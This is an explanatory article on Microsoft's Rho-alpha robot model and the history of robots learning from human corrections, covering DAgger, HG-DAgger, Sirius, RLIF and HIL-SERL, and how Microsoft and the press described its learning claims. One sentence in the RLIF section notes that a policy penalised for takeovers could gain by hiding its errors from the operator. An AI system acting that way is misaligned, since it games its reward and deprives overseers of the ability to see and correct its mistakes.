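# Rho-alpha: how Microsoft's robot model learns from human corrections during operation

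## How robots are taught by demonstration, and why they fail in use

Rho-alpha is an AI model that controls two-armed robots. It turns written instructions such as "Pull out the red wire", camera images and touch sensor readings into arm movements. Microsoft announced the model in January 2026, in *Advancing AI for the physical world*. There, Microsoft said it also aims to let people correct a robot's mistakes while it works, using a device such as a 3D mouse, and to have the model learn from those corrections.

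In July 2026, Murray, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, published a method for this kind of learning in *FlowDAgger*. In September 2026, the same group released Rho, a family of open-weights models, which anyone can download and retrain. Bagaria, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rho* how much corrections had improved the models.

### From a person's hands to a policy

A robot's policy is the function that turns what the robot senses, and usually an instruction, into movements. Engineers can write the policy by hand for a factory arm that repeats one motion. For an arm that has to find a plug on a cluttered table, they now mostly train one from examples, using a method called behaviour cloning. A person performs the task with the robot many times, and the recording pairs the camera images and arm positions at each moment with the movement the person commanded. Training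 then adjusts a neural network until it predicts the person's movement from the images and arm positions. It measures only how closely the network matches the person, not whether the robot finishes the task.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy built on a model already trained on images and text, so it starts with some knowledge of what a "red wire" looks like. Rho, for example, takes up to three camera views, an instruction and the current position of the arms. For each arm, it outputs ten numbers per control step: three for where the hand should go, six for how it should turn and one for how far the gripper should open. Two of the three robots that Rho supports run at 30 control steps a second.

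People supply the examples by teleoperation, driving the robot through a control device while a computer records. *RIO* (Ortega-Kral, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for connecting robots, sensors and control devices, supports keyboards, game controllers, phones, virtual-reality headsets, the SpaceMouse, and small replica arms whose joint movements the robot copies.

The SpaceMouse is a common make of 3D mouse, a knob on a desktop base. The operator pushes the knob forwards, sideways or up and down, or tilts and twists it, and the robot's hand moves or turns the same way. These movements cover all six ways a rigid object can move, so one knob can place one hand anywhere within reach, though the gripper needs a separate command. The device sends relative motion (a little to the left, a little down), so a person can take over in the middle of a task and carry on from wherever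 the robot's hand is. With a replica arm, the operator would first have to move the replica into the robot's posture.

Recordings of this kind are scarce compared with text and images. Ortega-Kral and colleagues describe Open X-Embodiment, which combines 60 datasets into a collection of just over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In Microsoft's announcement, Abhishek Gupta of the University of Washington said that teleoperation is standard practice but is impractical or impossible in many settings. For that reason, Microsoft also trained Rho-alpha on simulated robots.

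### From noise to movement

Most current policies predict a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, rather than one movement at a time. Rho's chunks usually span about one second. The robot may carry out the whole chunk or only the first part before the policy takes in new images, and until then it cannot adjust its motion to changes in front of the cameras.

Rho, like several other recent VLA models, makes its chunks by flow matching. The next second of the hand's path is like a string of thirty beads, one for each control step. The beads start at random positions, unrelated to the table or the plug. The network uses the camera images, the instruction and the current position of every bead to give each bead a direction and a speed. All the beads move a short way, and the network repeats the process from their new positions. After ten rounds, Rho's default, the beads form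 a smooth line from the hand to the plug, which the robot follows. The same procedure generates the hand's rotation and the gripper's opening.

The network learns these directions from the recordings. *ACG* (2025), a paper on VLA models of this type, describes how the training software blends a chunk recorded from a person's driving with some proportion of random noise. The network then has to predict the direction from the noise to the recording.

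The network starts from random noise so that it can produce different valid movements for the same task. If one operator reaches around a cup from the left and another from the right, a network that had to give a single answer might average the two and knock the cup over. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) saw little of this variety in the policies they trained. But for a given scene and instruction, the starting noise alone determines the movement, and Murray and colleagues built their correction method on that fact.

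### Fitting a model to one robot and one task

Broad training on many robots and tasks is seldom enough for a new job. Bagaria and colleagues say existing models have low success rates on unseen tasks and in new surroundings. According to Ortega-Kral and colleagues, users must in practice fine-tune current VLA models for each robot set-up. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a particular robot or task.

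The reasons are mostly mundane. The cameras are in different places, the arm has different proportions, and the same numerical command produces a different movement. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5, a strong VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, on their own robot without fine-tuning. The model followed the instructions but could not complete the grasp.

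The amount of data varies widely. For Rho's physical tests, the team used about 100 demonstrations of stacking and unstacking tumblers, about 150 of inserting a plug, and about 2,000 on BusyBox, a test box with buttons, switches, sliders and wires. An experienced operator needs less than 15 seconds for a typical BusyBox task, so the 2,000 demonstrations take perhaps eight hours of operating the robot, plus the time to reset the scene before each one.

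The future of VLA models is less certain than it was. *MotorMind* (2026) and *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) both describe systems in which a general vision-language model, without any robot training, controls the arm through an explicit description of its available movements. In the experiments in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, fine-tuned VLA models needed about 30 demonstrations per task to match such a system, and even after 50 their performance dropped clearly more than that system's when the objects or their positions changed. However, 30 demonstrations is not many, and the comparison covers only the tasks that the experimenters chose.

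Fine-tuning also causes forgetting, the loss of skill on old tasks when a model trains on a new one. In simulation, Murray and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 that succeeded in 40% of attempts at a hammering task and averaged 96% on five other tasks. After full fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of hammering, its success rate rose to 80% on hammering but fell to an average of 2% on the other five. Garg and colleagues saw a similar loss on a real robot when a model fine-tuned only on picking things up began to reach for the wrong object and lost the motion of putting the object down.

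A collapse on that scale is avoidable, at least under some conditions. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained models keep most of their old skills if the training mixes in a small store of old examples. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting with reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) when the updates touch only a small set of added weights. Results on real robots have been less encouraging. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), plain fine-tuning on one real task after another caused severe forgetting, though a more careful procedure succeeded on a sequence of ten real tasks. The paper also criticises earlier tests for making models look more robust than they are. How much a robot forgets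 therefore depends heavily on how it is trained. Andrey Kolobov, who leads the Rho project, acknowledged in the TechTalks article *Microsoft’s new Rho-alpha model brings tactile sensing to robotics* that as Rho-alpha learns from feedback on one task, its performance on the tasks it is not practising may degrade.

### How a small error grows

Even careful fine-tuning leaves a weakness that comes from the demonstrations. The person who drove the robot was good at the task, so the recordings cover the states (arrangements of robot and objects at a given moment) that a good operator passes through. In recordings of a plug being inserted, for example, the plug is straight and the hand is above the socket. The policy copies this well but not perfectly, and it might bring the plug down a few millimetres too far to the left. The plug then rests against the rim of the socket, and no recording shows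 what to do from there. The policy still outputs a movement, which may tilt the plug and lead to a state even further from anything in the data.

The mismatch between the states in a robot's training data and the states it meets in use is called distribution shift, or covariate shift. The worsening mistakes that follow are called compounding errors. As *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) describes, a wrong action in a new state can carry the robot further from its training data, where its next actions are even more wrong.

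Removing mistakes from demonstrations may make a robot more likely to fail in use, because it can also remove the recoveries that follow them. The Rho team cut segments with erroneous motions from the demonstrations for its three robots. Bagaria and colleagues note that other developers keep flawed demonstrations in the early stages of training so that the model learns how a person recovers.

In several of Rho's tests, the robot had 30 seconds for a task at 30 control steps a second, or 900 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that at each step it had a 0.1% chance of leaving the states that its demonstrations covered. Its chance of staying within them for the whole task would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 900 times, or about 41%, so it would stray at some point in about 59% of runs.

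A robot that strays into an unfamiliar state has not necessarily failed, because it can drift back. If it never does, a slip at step 100 spoils the remaining 800 steps, and on the same assumptions the robot spends an average of about 307 of its 900 steps in unfamiliar states. If each slip affected only the step on which it occurred, the average would be 0.9. Because slips can compound in this way, the total error of behaviour cloning grows, in the worst case, with the square of the task's length, as *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) discusses. A task twice as long can therefore bring four times the error. The worst case is not typical, and behaviour cloning often works. The paper's experiments indicated that the benchmarks then in common use were too easy to expose the problem.

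Action chunks look like a partial cure, but the evidence on how much they reduce compounding errors is mixed. A robot that carries out 25 movements from each chunk runs its policy 36 times in 900 steps. If the 0.1% applied to each run, the chance of straying would drop to about 3.5%, though the real chance is surely higher, because 25 movements without a fresh image are riskier than one. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunks do reduce compounding errors, but that in many settings a policy which produced single movements from slightly old images did just as well. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the benefit to long chunks partly making up for a policy's lack of memory. Human demonstrators act partly from memory, while typical policies take in only the latest one or two images. When the demonstrations came from an automated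 expert that used no memory, running the policy at every step, or nearly so, tended to work best. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, switching to this kind of demonstrator made much more difference than measures against compounding errors. Under either explanation, a robot that uses chunks still has no example of a plug stuck on the rim to learn from.

One way to supply the missing data is to collect more demonstrations beforehand. An operator can start some recordings from awkward positions, but the most important states to cover are the ones this particular policy will stray into, and those are hard to predict. The workplace adds unfamiliar objects, quirks of the individual robot and rare cases that no training mixture covered, according to Murray and colleagues. With about 150 demonstrations of packing a toolbox, the best of the three models that the Rho team compared still failed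 in more than half of its trials. Each new batch of data also requires another round of fine-tuning, which risks making the model forget what it learned earlier.

The other option is to put the robot to work, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and train on what the person did. The examples then come from the states in which the policy failed. But somebody has to watch the robot and step in at the right moment, and the developers need a way to change the model after a few corrections without making it worse at tasks it could already do.

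## 2011 to 2024: learning from a person who takes over

Researchers were training policies on the states that those policies reach by mistake long before VLA models existed. The standard method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which they presented at a conference in 2011, describe it as a loop:

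1. An expert performs the task, and a policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy runs, and a computer records every state it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
4. The new pairs of state and action join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

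In step 2, the expert can also take the controls for a random share of the time, which shrinks each round. Without the expert's control, a poor early policy may fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

### Why the errors grow more slowly

Suppose a task has T steps, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. If a policy trained by plain imitation disagrees with the expert in a small share ε of the states in the expert's own recordings, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Ross and colleagues proved that with DAgger the excess is at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is instead the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately.

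For a 900-step task with an error rate of 0.1%, the limit for plain imitation is 810, nearly the whole task. If the expert can undo any single wrong action with a penalty of no more than 10, the limit for DAgger is 9 plus the constant.

In the proof, the policy does the first part of the task and then hands over to the expert, who does the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the outcome only if the policy's action at that step differs from the expert's, and then it adds at most u. After T such moves, the policy does the whole task, and the additions total at most uTε.

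The result holds only under several conditions. Some policy of the chosen type must be able to copy the expert well in all the collected states, including the awkward ones. Over the rounds, the training method must do nearly as well as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The proof guarantees this by assuming that the training error is strongly convex, a mathematical condition that deep neural networks do not generally meet. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. Most importantly for robots, the expert must be able to recover from a wrong movement. If a plug ends up resting on the rim of a socket, the expert can fix it in a second or two, but if the robot drops a glass, u is as large as the rest of the task and DAgger's limit is no better than plain imitation's.

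DAgger helped where extra demonstrations did not. One test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that floats in space. A simple controller trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, even when given more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger it almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 images each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so no recording showed how to get free once stuck. DAgger added those stuck positions to the data, along with the buttons the expert would have pressed.

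### Letting the person decide when to take over

Unlike the planning program in the Mario test, a person cannot label an unlimited number of states. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second task at 20 control steps a second produces 600 states, and somebody would have to work out the right movement of the robot's hand for each one.

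Many of those labels would also be wrong. People steer by watching what their last movement did and adjusting the next one. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that an operator who only labels gets no such feedback, because a half-trained policy is driving and the machine never carries out the operator's commands. If the machine obeys the operator at random moments, the controls seem to lag and people overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they set an aircraft oscillating.

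In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the operator watches the policy, takes over when it is heading for trouble, and keeps full control until they hand it back. Only the operator's movements during the takeover, called corrections, go into the dataset. The operator therefore always drives normally, and the examples still start from states the policy has strayed into.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Its policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are too small to support firm conclusions, as the researchers acknowledge. In simulation, where they could run more tests, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in its later rounds.

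They also used the takeovers to estimate where the policy was unreliable. The policy was a group of networks, and the researchers measured its doubt by how much the networks' outputs differed. They set a threshold by averaging the doubt at the most recent takeovers. When the simulated car started from states below the threshold, its collision rate was one-twelfth of the rate from states above it. The method assumes an operator who can spot danger and react in time, and the paper warns against using it where people cannot.

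HG-DAgger is still a standard point of comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026) includes it among the baselines on five real manipulation tasks.

### What to do with the robot's own movements

A robot hand often lacks the margin for error that lets a car stay on the road when it is slightly off course. Mandlekar and colleagues use the term "bottlenecks" for the parts of a task that leave little room for error, such as inserting a coffee pod into its holder. Operators tend to take over just before a bottleneck and hand back control just after it, so the takeovers show both where the difficult part is and how to get through it.

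HG-DAgger discards the data recorded while the robot acts on its own. A policy trained without this data can change considerably between training rounds and start making new mistakes that no one has corrected yet. Intervention Weighted Regression, proposed by Mandlekar and colleagues, keeps both kinds of data and draws half of each training batch from the corrections and half from the robot's own actions. If corrections make up a tenth of the recorded steps, each correction step counts nine times as much as a step by the robot.

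The researchers tested the method in simulation, with operators who steered the arm by moving a smartphone. On a task of threading a rod through a ring, a policy trained on 30 demonstrations succeeded 58% of the time. After three rounds of corrections, the success rate was 87% with Intervention Weighted Regression and 75% with HG-DAgger. Using the same amount of extra human control to collect complete demonstrations instead gave 77%. On the coffee task, averaged over three operators, Intervention Weighted Regression raised the success rate from 52% to 88%, compared with 70% for HG-DAgger and 65% for complete demonstrations. These figures somewhat overstate the performance of every method, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

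Most of the gain came from how the method used the data. On the threading task, a policy trained by Intervention Weighted Regression on the data collected for HG-DAgger still reached 87%. Repeated rounds mattered less than one might expect from DAgger's theory. One large round of corrections did about as well as three small ones on threading, but about 7 percentage points worse on the coffee task, which has more bottlenecks. Murray and colleagues still used the equal split in 2026, though they kept only the robot's successful runs.

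### Sirius: learning on the job

Up to this point, corrections were a way of collecting training data before a robot went to work. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sirius, a system that collects them while the robot works. A person watches the robot and takes over with a SpaceMouse when necessary. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on everything recorded so far, and the new policy then replaces the old one. The task gets done every time because the person can step in, and the aim is for these interventions to become rarer.

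Sirius sorts the recorded steps into four kinds: the original demonstrations, the robot's ordinary movements, the person's corrections, and the robot's movements just before a takeover. The last kind is new, and a policy should not learn to copy it, because the robot was probably doing something wrong when the person took over. Liu and colleagues found that their operator took about two seconds to react, during which the robot made about 15 movements, so they treated the 15 movements before each takeover as suspect.

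They then fixed how much each kind should count. Corrections make up half of the training, suspect movements none of it, and demonstrations keep their natural share. Ordinary movements fill the rest. The weight of a single step is its kind's share in training divided by its share in the recordings. With invented shares for the recordings, the calculation looks like this:

| Kind of movement | Share of recordings | Share of training | Weight of each step |
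|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Ordinary robot movement | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Correction | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The tests covered two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods into a drawer. Each task began with 30 to 80 demonstrations and ran for three rounds. Liu and colleagues report that the robot's success rate when working alone was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware than with the best earlier methods, which included Intervention Weighted Regression. The person also spent a smaller share of the time controlling the robot from round to round. In simulation, policies did worse when corrections made up much more or much less than half of the training.

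A robot that records all its work soon has more data than it needs. In the simulated nut-assembly task, Sirius accumulated over 3,000 runs. Liu and colleagues kept only 500, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first. The resulting policies were at least as good as those trained on all the runs, and training converged twice as fast, which suggests that runs with few takeovers add little.

The evidence is limited because one operator handled each task, and in the real-robot experiments the researchers trained each method once and tested it over 32 attempts. A more serious problem for workplace use is that the person had to watch the robot constantly, even when it needed no help.

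Later systems tried to reduce how much a person has to watch the robots. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) extends Sirius to groups of robots and to many tasks, including ten in the real world, and adds software that predicts failures. *ARMADA* (2025) also detects failures automatically. After two rounds of fine-tuning, the share of human control had fallen by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius, although ARMADA's share had started higher.

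### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Sirius can ignore a bad movement but cannot learn to avoid it, because imitation has no way to represent what not to do. A policy trained by imitation also cannot be expected to outperform the person it copies, and people are often slow and clumsy when they drive a robot arm with a knob. Reinforcement learning removes both limits because it shifts the policy towards actions that earn more reward. But somebody must define the reward, and the robot may need a very large number of attempts.

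*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gets its reward from the takeover. Its premise is that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well. The paper's example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation.

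The step just before a takeover receives a reward of −1, and every other step receives 0. The learning algorithm also trains a second network to estimate the total future reward from each state and action, so earlier actions that lead to a takeover are penalized too. If future rewards shrink by 1% per step, an action that leads to a takeover ten steps later carries a penalty of about 0.9. The policy learns to choose actions that avoid takeovers. The person's movements during the takeover also go into the data, but they do not have to be good.

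The timing of the takeovers does have to be informative. RLIF assumes that people usually step in when the policy's action is clearly worse than the alternative, and seldom otherwise. Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated walking robot and a simulated expert that scored only about 20 on a scale where 100 is good performance. With well-timed takeovers, RLIF reached 103. With takeovers at random moments it reached 19, and HG-DAgger reached 12. At least in simulation, a weak expert was therefore enough if it took over at the right times. An operator who steps in out of boredom, or who misses half the errors, would teach the policy much less. RLIF also penalises takeovers rather than the errors themselves, so a policy could in principle gain by making its errors harder to notice.

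On a real arm, with a person using a 3D mouse, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance. It succeeded in every test after six rounds, which took 20 minutes in all. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

### HIL-SERL: corrections and practice together

A year later, part of the same group at the University of California, Berkeley, combined corrections with a reward for finishing the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) described the system, called HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

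The operator first spends about five minutes collecting images of success and failure, which are used to train a small network to detect whether the task is done. The robot receives a reward only when the network detects success. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and starts the robot practising, using a SpaceMouse to correct it. The computer stores demonstrations in one dataset and the robot's own attempts in another, and adds corrections to both. Each training batch draws equally from the two datasets, so corrections again have more weight than their share of the data.

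Luo and colleagues found that policies improved faster when the operator made short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They advise against regularly guiding the robot all the way to success early on, because this makes the estimates of future reward too high and training unstable.

HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of the 12 tasks below. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies by imitation. For the first ten tasks, they used HG-DAgger with the same number of practice runs as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. For the last two, where takeovers are impractical, they used demonstrations without corrections.

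| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success with imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| IKEA shelf, one side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
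| IKEA shelf, other side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object from arm to arm | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | not given | not given |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

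Imitation averaged 49.7% success and 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 100% and 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL is faster because its reward shrinks the later it arrives. Imitation has no reward for finishing sooner and reproduces the operator's hesitations.

The corrections were essential for only some tasks. Without them, and with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so, the same system succeeded in 48% of attempts with the memory card and none with the dashboard, but still flipped the object in the pan every time. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed every attempt at all three tasks.

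These results are strong. A hundred successes in a row on a real robot is rare in this literature, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The comparison with imitation is less conclusive. Mandlekar and colleagues had already shown that discarding the robot's own movements, as HG-DAgger does, hurts performance, and the HIL-SERL experiments did not include Intervention Weighted Regression or Sirius. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing HIL-SERL with a weak form of imitation. HIL-SERL has itself become a baseline, and *ReF-HIL* tests it alongside HG-DAgger.

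### The problem of size

Nearly all these methods trained small policies for one task each. The kart's controller was a single linear formula. The policy in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments was a two-layer network that received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images. Judging by its published dimensions, it had somewhat over 100,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Sirius and HIL-SERL used cameras, but with compact image networks. Rho, by comparison, has about 5 billion parameters.

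A policy with one task has no other skills to lose. It can also be retrained on all its data, as step 4 of DAgger requires, because the whole collection may be a few hundred recordings. This is seldom possible with a large pretrained model. Bagaria and colleagues trained Rho on recordings from more than a dozen kinds of robot, some of them proprietary, together with images and text. A factory that downloads the model and collects 15 corrections cannot repeat that training with the corrections added. If the factory trains the model on the corrections alone, the model risks losing other skills, as happens after ordinary fine-tuning.

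Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to a flow-matching model. HIL-SERL's policy produces a movement in a single pass through a small network, so the training software can easily adjust the network to favour movements with a higher estimated reward. A flow-matching model builds its action chunk over ten rounds, and the same adjustment would have to be calculated back through all of them, in a network thousands of times larger. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented RECAP, one way to avoid this problem.

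Murray and colleagues later used corrections on the hammering task to fine-tune π0.5, a large model. They trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to reduce computation and disrupt the model less. Success at hammering rose to 68%, while the average on the five other tasks fell to 30%. That drop is less severe than the collapse after full fine-tuning on demonstrations, but it would still make the robot useless for most of its previous work. Limiting the number of weights that change coincided with little forgetting in *Simple Recipe Works*, but it is evidently not enough alone. By 2024 researchers knew how to collect corrections and how heavily to weight them, but not which part of a large model the corrections should change.

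## January 2026: what Microsoft announced and showed

On 21 January 2026, Microsoft announced Rho-alpha as its first robotics model derived from Phi, its series of vision-language models. Microsoft called it a "VLA+" model because it uses touch as well as the usual cameras and instructions, and because the company wanted it to keep learning from people while in use. Microsoft was also working on adding force sensing.

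Organisations could apply to try Rho-alpha on their own robots through a Research Early Access Program, but the model was not available to download. Microsoft planned to offer it later on Foundry, its platform for AI models. Teradyne Robotics took part in the programme, and Bagaria and colleagues thank the company for technical support in their later tests of Rho. In the longer term, Microsoft wanted robot makers, installers and business users to use their own data to train and continuously adapt their own cloud-hosted models.

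The announcement consisted mostly of short videos and statements of intent. It gave no success rates and did not explain how a correction would change the model. Microsoft promised a technical description "in the coming months". The technical report that followed in September describes Rho, which has no touch input, so its results do not show how well the model in the January videos performs.

Six of the videos show the robot operating a BusyBox at normal speed, each following one instruction, such as "Turn the knob to position 5". Microsoft's researchers designed this box to test whether a robot that has learned to use a control can still use it when the box looks different. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026) reports that π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 struggled after the researchers rearranged some of the box's modules. Microsoft did not say whether the box in the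 Rho-alpha videos had the same layout as in the training data. The clips are evidence that Rho-alpha could follow six instructions, but not of how often it succeeded or how well it handled changes.

Microsoft was also evaluating Rho-alpha on humanoid robots, and some press coverage included a photograph of one. Two days after the announcement, TechTalks reported that the model could only control the handling of objects, not a humanoid's body or a robot's mobile base. Its training data came mostly from two-finger grippers, so the model would need additional data to work with suction cups or a many-fingered hand.

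### How the model uses touch

Andrey Kolobov explained to TechTalks how Rho-alpha processes touch. Its large vision-language model processes the images and the instruction. A much smaller network, called the action expert, combines the result with the position of the arms to produce the movements. Touch readings, which measure the forces on the gripper's fingertips, bypass the large model and go to the action expert.

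Touch can supply information that the cameras miss. When a gripper pushes a plug towards a socket, the gripper may block the view, and a plug resting on the rim can look almost the same as one that has started to slide in. The forces on the fingertips differ between the two cases, but they can change quickly, and the large model is too slow to process every new reading.

Kolobov's long-term goal was for the action expert, or part of it, to process touch and arm position much more often than images and text. TechTalks wrote that the robot could already react "instantly" to resistance, a stronger claim than Kolobov made. If faster processing was still a goal, the January model probably had a pathway for fast touch reactions but did not yet use it at full speed.

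Recordings with touch data are even scarcer than other robot recordings. Microsoft therefore generated examples in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, where simulated robots learned tasks by reinforcement learning. It combined these examples with recordings from physical robots and with questions and answers about images from the web.

Simulated contact is not quite like real contact, but Kolobov said the team did not rely on a close match. The simulated data was meant to teach the model roughly what touch and force feedback look like and how they can help. For example, a sudden rise in force usually means the arm has hit something. According to TechTalks, the simulated data reduces the amount of real data needed for fine-tuning, though neither Kolobov nor Microsoft said by how much.

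### The plug video

Another video shows two UR5e arms, a common industrial model, with touch sensors on their grippers. The instruction is to pick up a power plug and insert it into the bottom socket of a square surge protector. The right arm has trouble inserting the plug, and a person guides it in real time.

Microsoft wrote that better sensing can help Rho-alpha adjust its movements, but that robots can still make mistakes they struggle to recover from without a person's help. In the attempt shown in the plug video, for example, touch sensors alone were not enough.

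The video shows that a person could help the robot during a task. This is useful in itself, because a robot that gets stuck would otherwise have to stop or start again. Every method based on takeovers also depends on a person being able to intervene this way.

But the video contains no evidence that the robot learned from the help, because a robot whose policy never changes could have behaved the same way. Microsoft did not state whether it recorded the person's movements or trained the model on them, or how the robot did on its next attempt.

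Even a successful next attempt would have been weak evidence that the model had learned. A policy that inserts the plug in half of its attempts has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row without learning anything. A convincing test would measure the success rate from a set of starting positions, train the model on corrections, and then measure the rate again from the same positions without human help. It would also repeat some older tasks to check whether the model had forgotten them.

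"Real time" is therefore ambiguous in descriptions of Rho-alpha. It can mean that a person helps the robot while it works, as in the video, or that the policy itself changes during the work. Much of the confusion in the coverage comes from conflating the two.

### From "working toward" to "learns continually"

Microsoft described the learning as an aim on the research page that carried the announcement, but as something the model could already do on *Rho-Alpha*, a page in the Azure AI labs section of its website. A copy of the labs page from 1 February shares most of its text with the announcement. By 13 June, Microsoft had rewritten the labs page to make a stronger claim about the learning, and the text was unchanged on 18 July.

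| Microsoft page | Improvement during use | Learning from corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Research page, last modified 26 January | "we are working toward enabling" it | "focused on tooling and model adaptation techniques" to enable it |
| Azure labs page, 1 February | "our work enables" it | the model "can continue learning" online |
| Azure labs page, 13 June and 18 July | the model "learns continually" | it adapts "without an explicit retraining cycle" |

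In machine learning, "online" means that a model learns from data as it arrives rather than from a fixed dataset. The February wording therefore described a working ability, although the site labelled the project an "Experiment".

In January, Microsoft presented corrections as a way to help a robot recover when something went wrong. By June, it said they also let robots adapt to new environments and tasks, and improve after they ship instead of being "frozen." The June page still described Rho-alpha as an early-access research model and cited no measurements of this learning.

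Press coverage suggests that a strong version of Microsoft's claim about learning was already in circulation on the first day. According to The Robot Report's *Microsoft Research reveals Rho-alpha vision-language-action model for robots* (2026), published on 21 January, Microsoft claimed that Rho-alpha can continually improve with people's feedback. The article also says that corrections from a 3D mouse help the model to "continue learning", which is nearly the same wording as on Microsoft's February labs page. Both the article and the labs page describe force sensing as still in development but do not qualify learning in that way.

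The Robot Report also included details from the research page that are missing from the labs page, such as the promise of a technical description. Its writer may have used both pages, an earlier version of the research page, or separate material for journalists. The writer may also have paraphrased loosely, but the close match with the labs page makes that less likely.

The cautious wording was public by 22 January, when eWEEK's *Microsoft Debuts Rho-alpha Robotics Model for Next Phase of ‘Physical AI’* (2026) reported that Microsoft was "working toward" learning during deployment and was still developing the tools for it. The two descriptions appeared within about a day of each other, and the available dates do not show which came first.

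They also do not prove that Microsoft toned down the announcement. Microsoft's record for the research page counts 60 revisions and dates the last change to 26 January, but it does not include the revisions' contents. Some may be drafts from before publication, and the later changes may not have concerned learning. The labs page is the only one for which dated copies prove that Microsoft changed what it wrote about learning.

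### How the press reported it

Many reports described the learning as a finished feature. Turing Post, a newsletter that covered the launch the same day, wrote that Rho-alpha "keeps improving during deployment" and learns online when a person steps in. The newsletter has since updated the article, so the original wording may have been different. TechTalks wrote on 23 January that the model keeps learning after deployment and uses an operator's corrections to update its policy.

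On 1 February, Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that the model "is designed to improve over time", which could describe either a finished or an unfinished product. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils first robotics model targeted at boosting physical AI* reported that operators provide feedback "that the system can learn from over time". TechRadar was more careful about the sensors, saying that their effectiveness was still being evaluated.

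Electronics For You's *Teaching Robots To Handle Change* made the strongest claims, stating that the system learns from corrections, that this reduces downtime, and that it helps robots improve while they operate in homes, labs and other places. Microsoft's announcement contained no downtime figures and no example of a robot improving in a home or anywhere else.

Microsoft was partly responsible for the journalists' exaggeration, because anyone who relied on its labs page would have described the feature much as the page did. The plug video probably added to the impression, because it came directly after the paragraph about learning from corrections. eWEEK described the video more accurately, as an example of a person helping with a difficult case, and inferred that robots in practical use may need such help for some time.

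The strong wording may also have had some basis. Microsoft published a working method, FlowDAgger, six months later, so its researchers could well have had an early version in January. But outsiders had no results to judge it by, and the public evidence supported only the description "working toward".

### Kolobov on forgetting and updates

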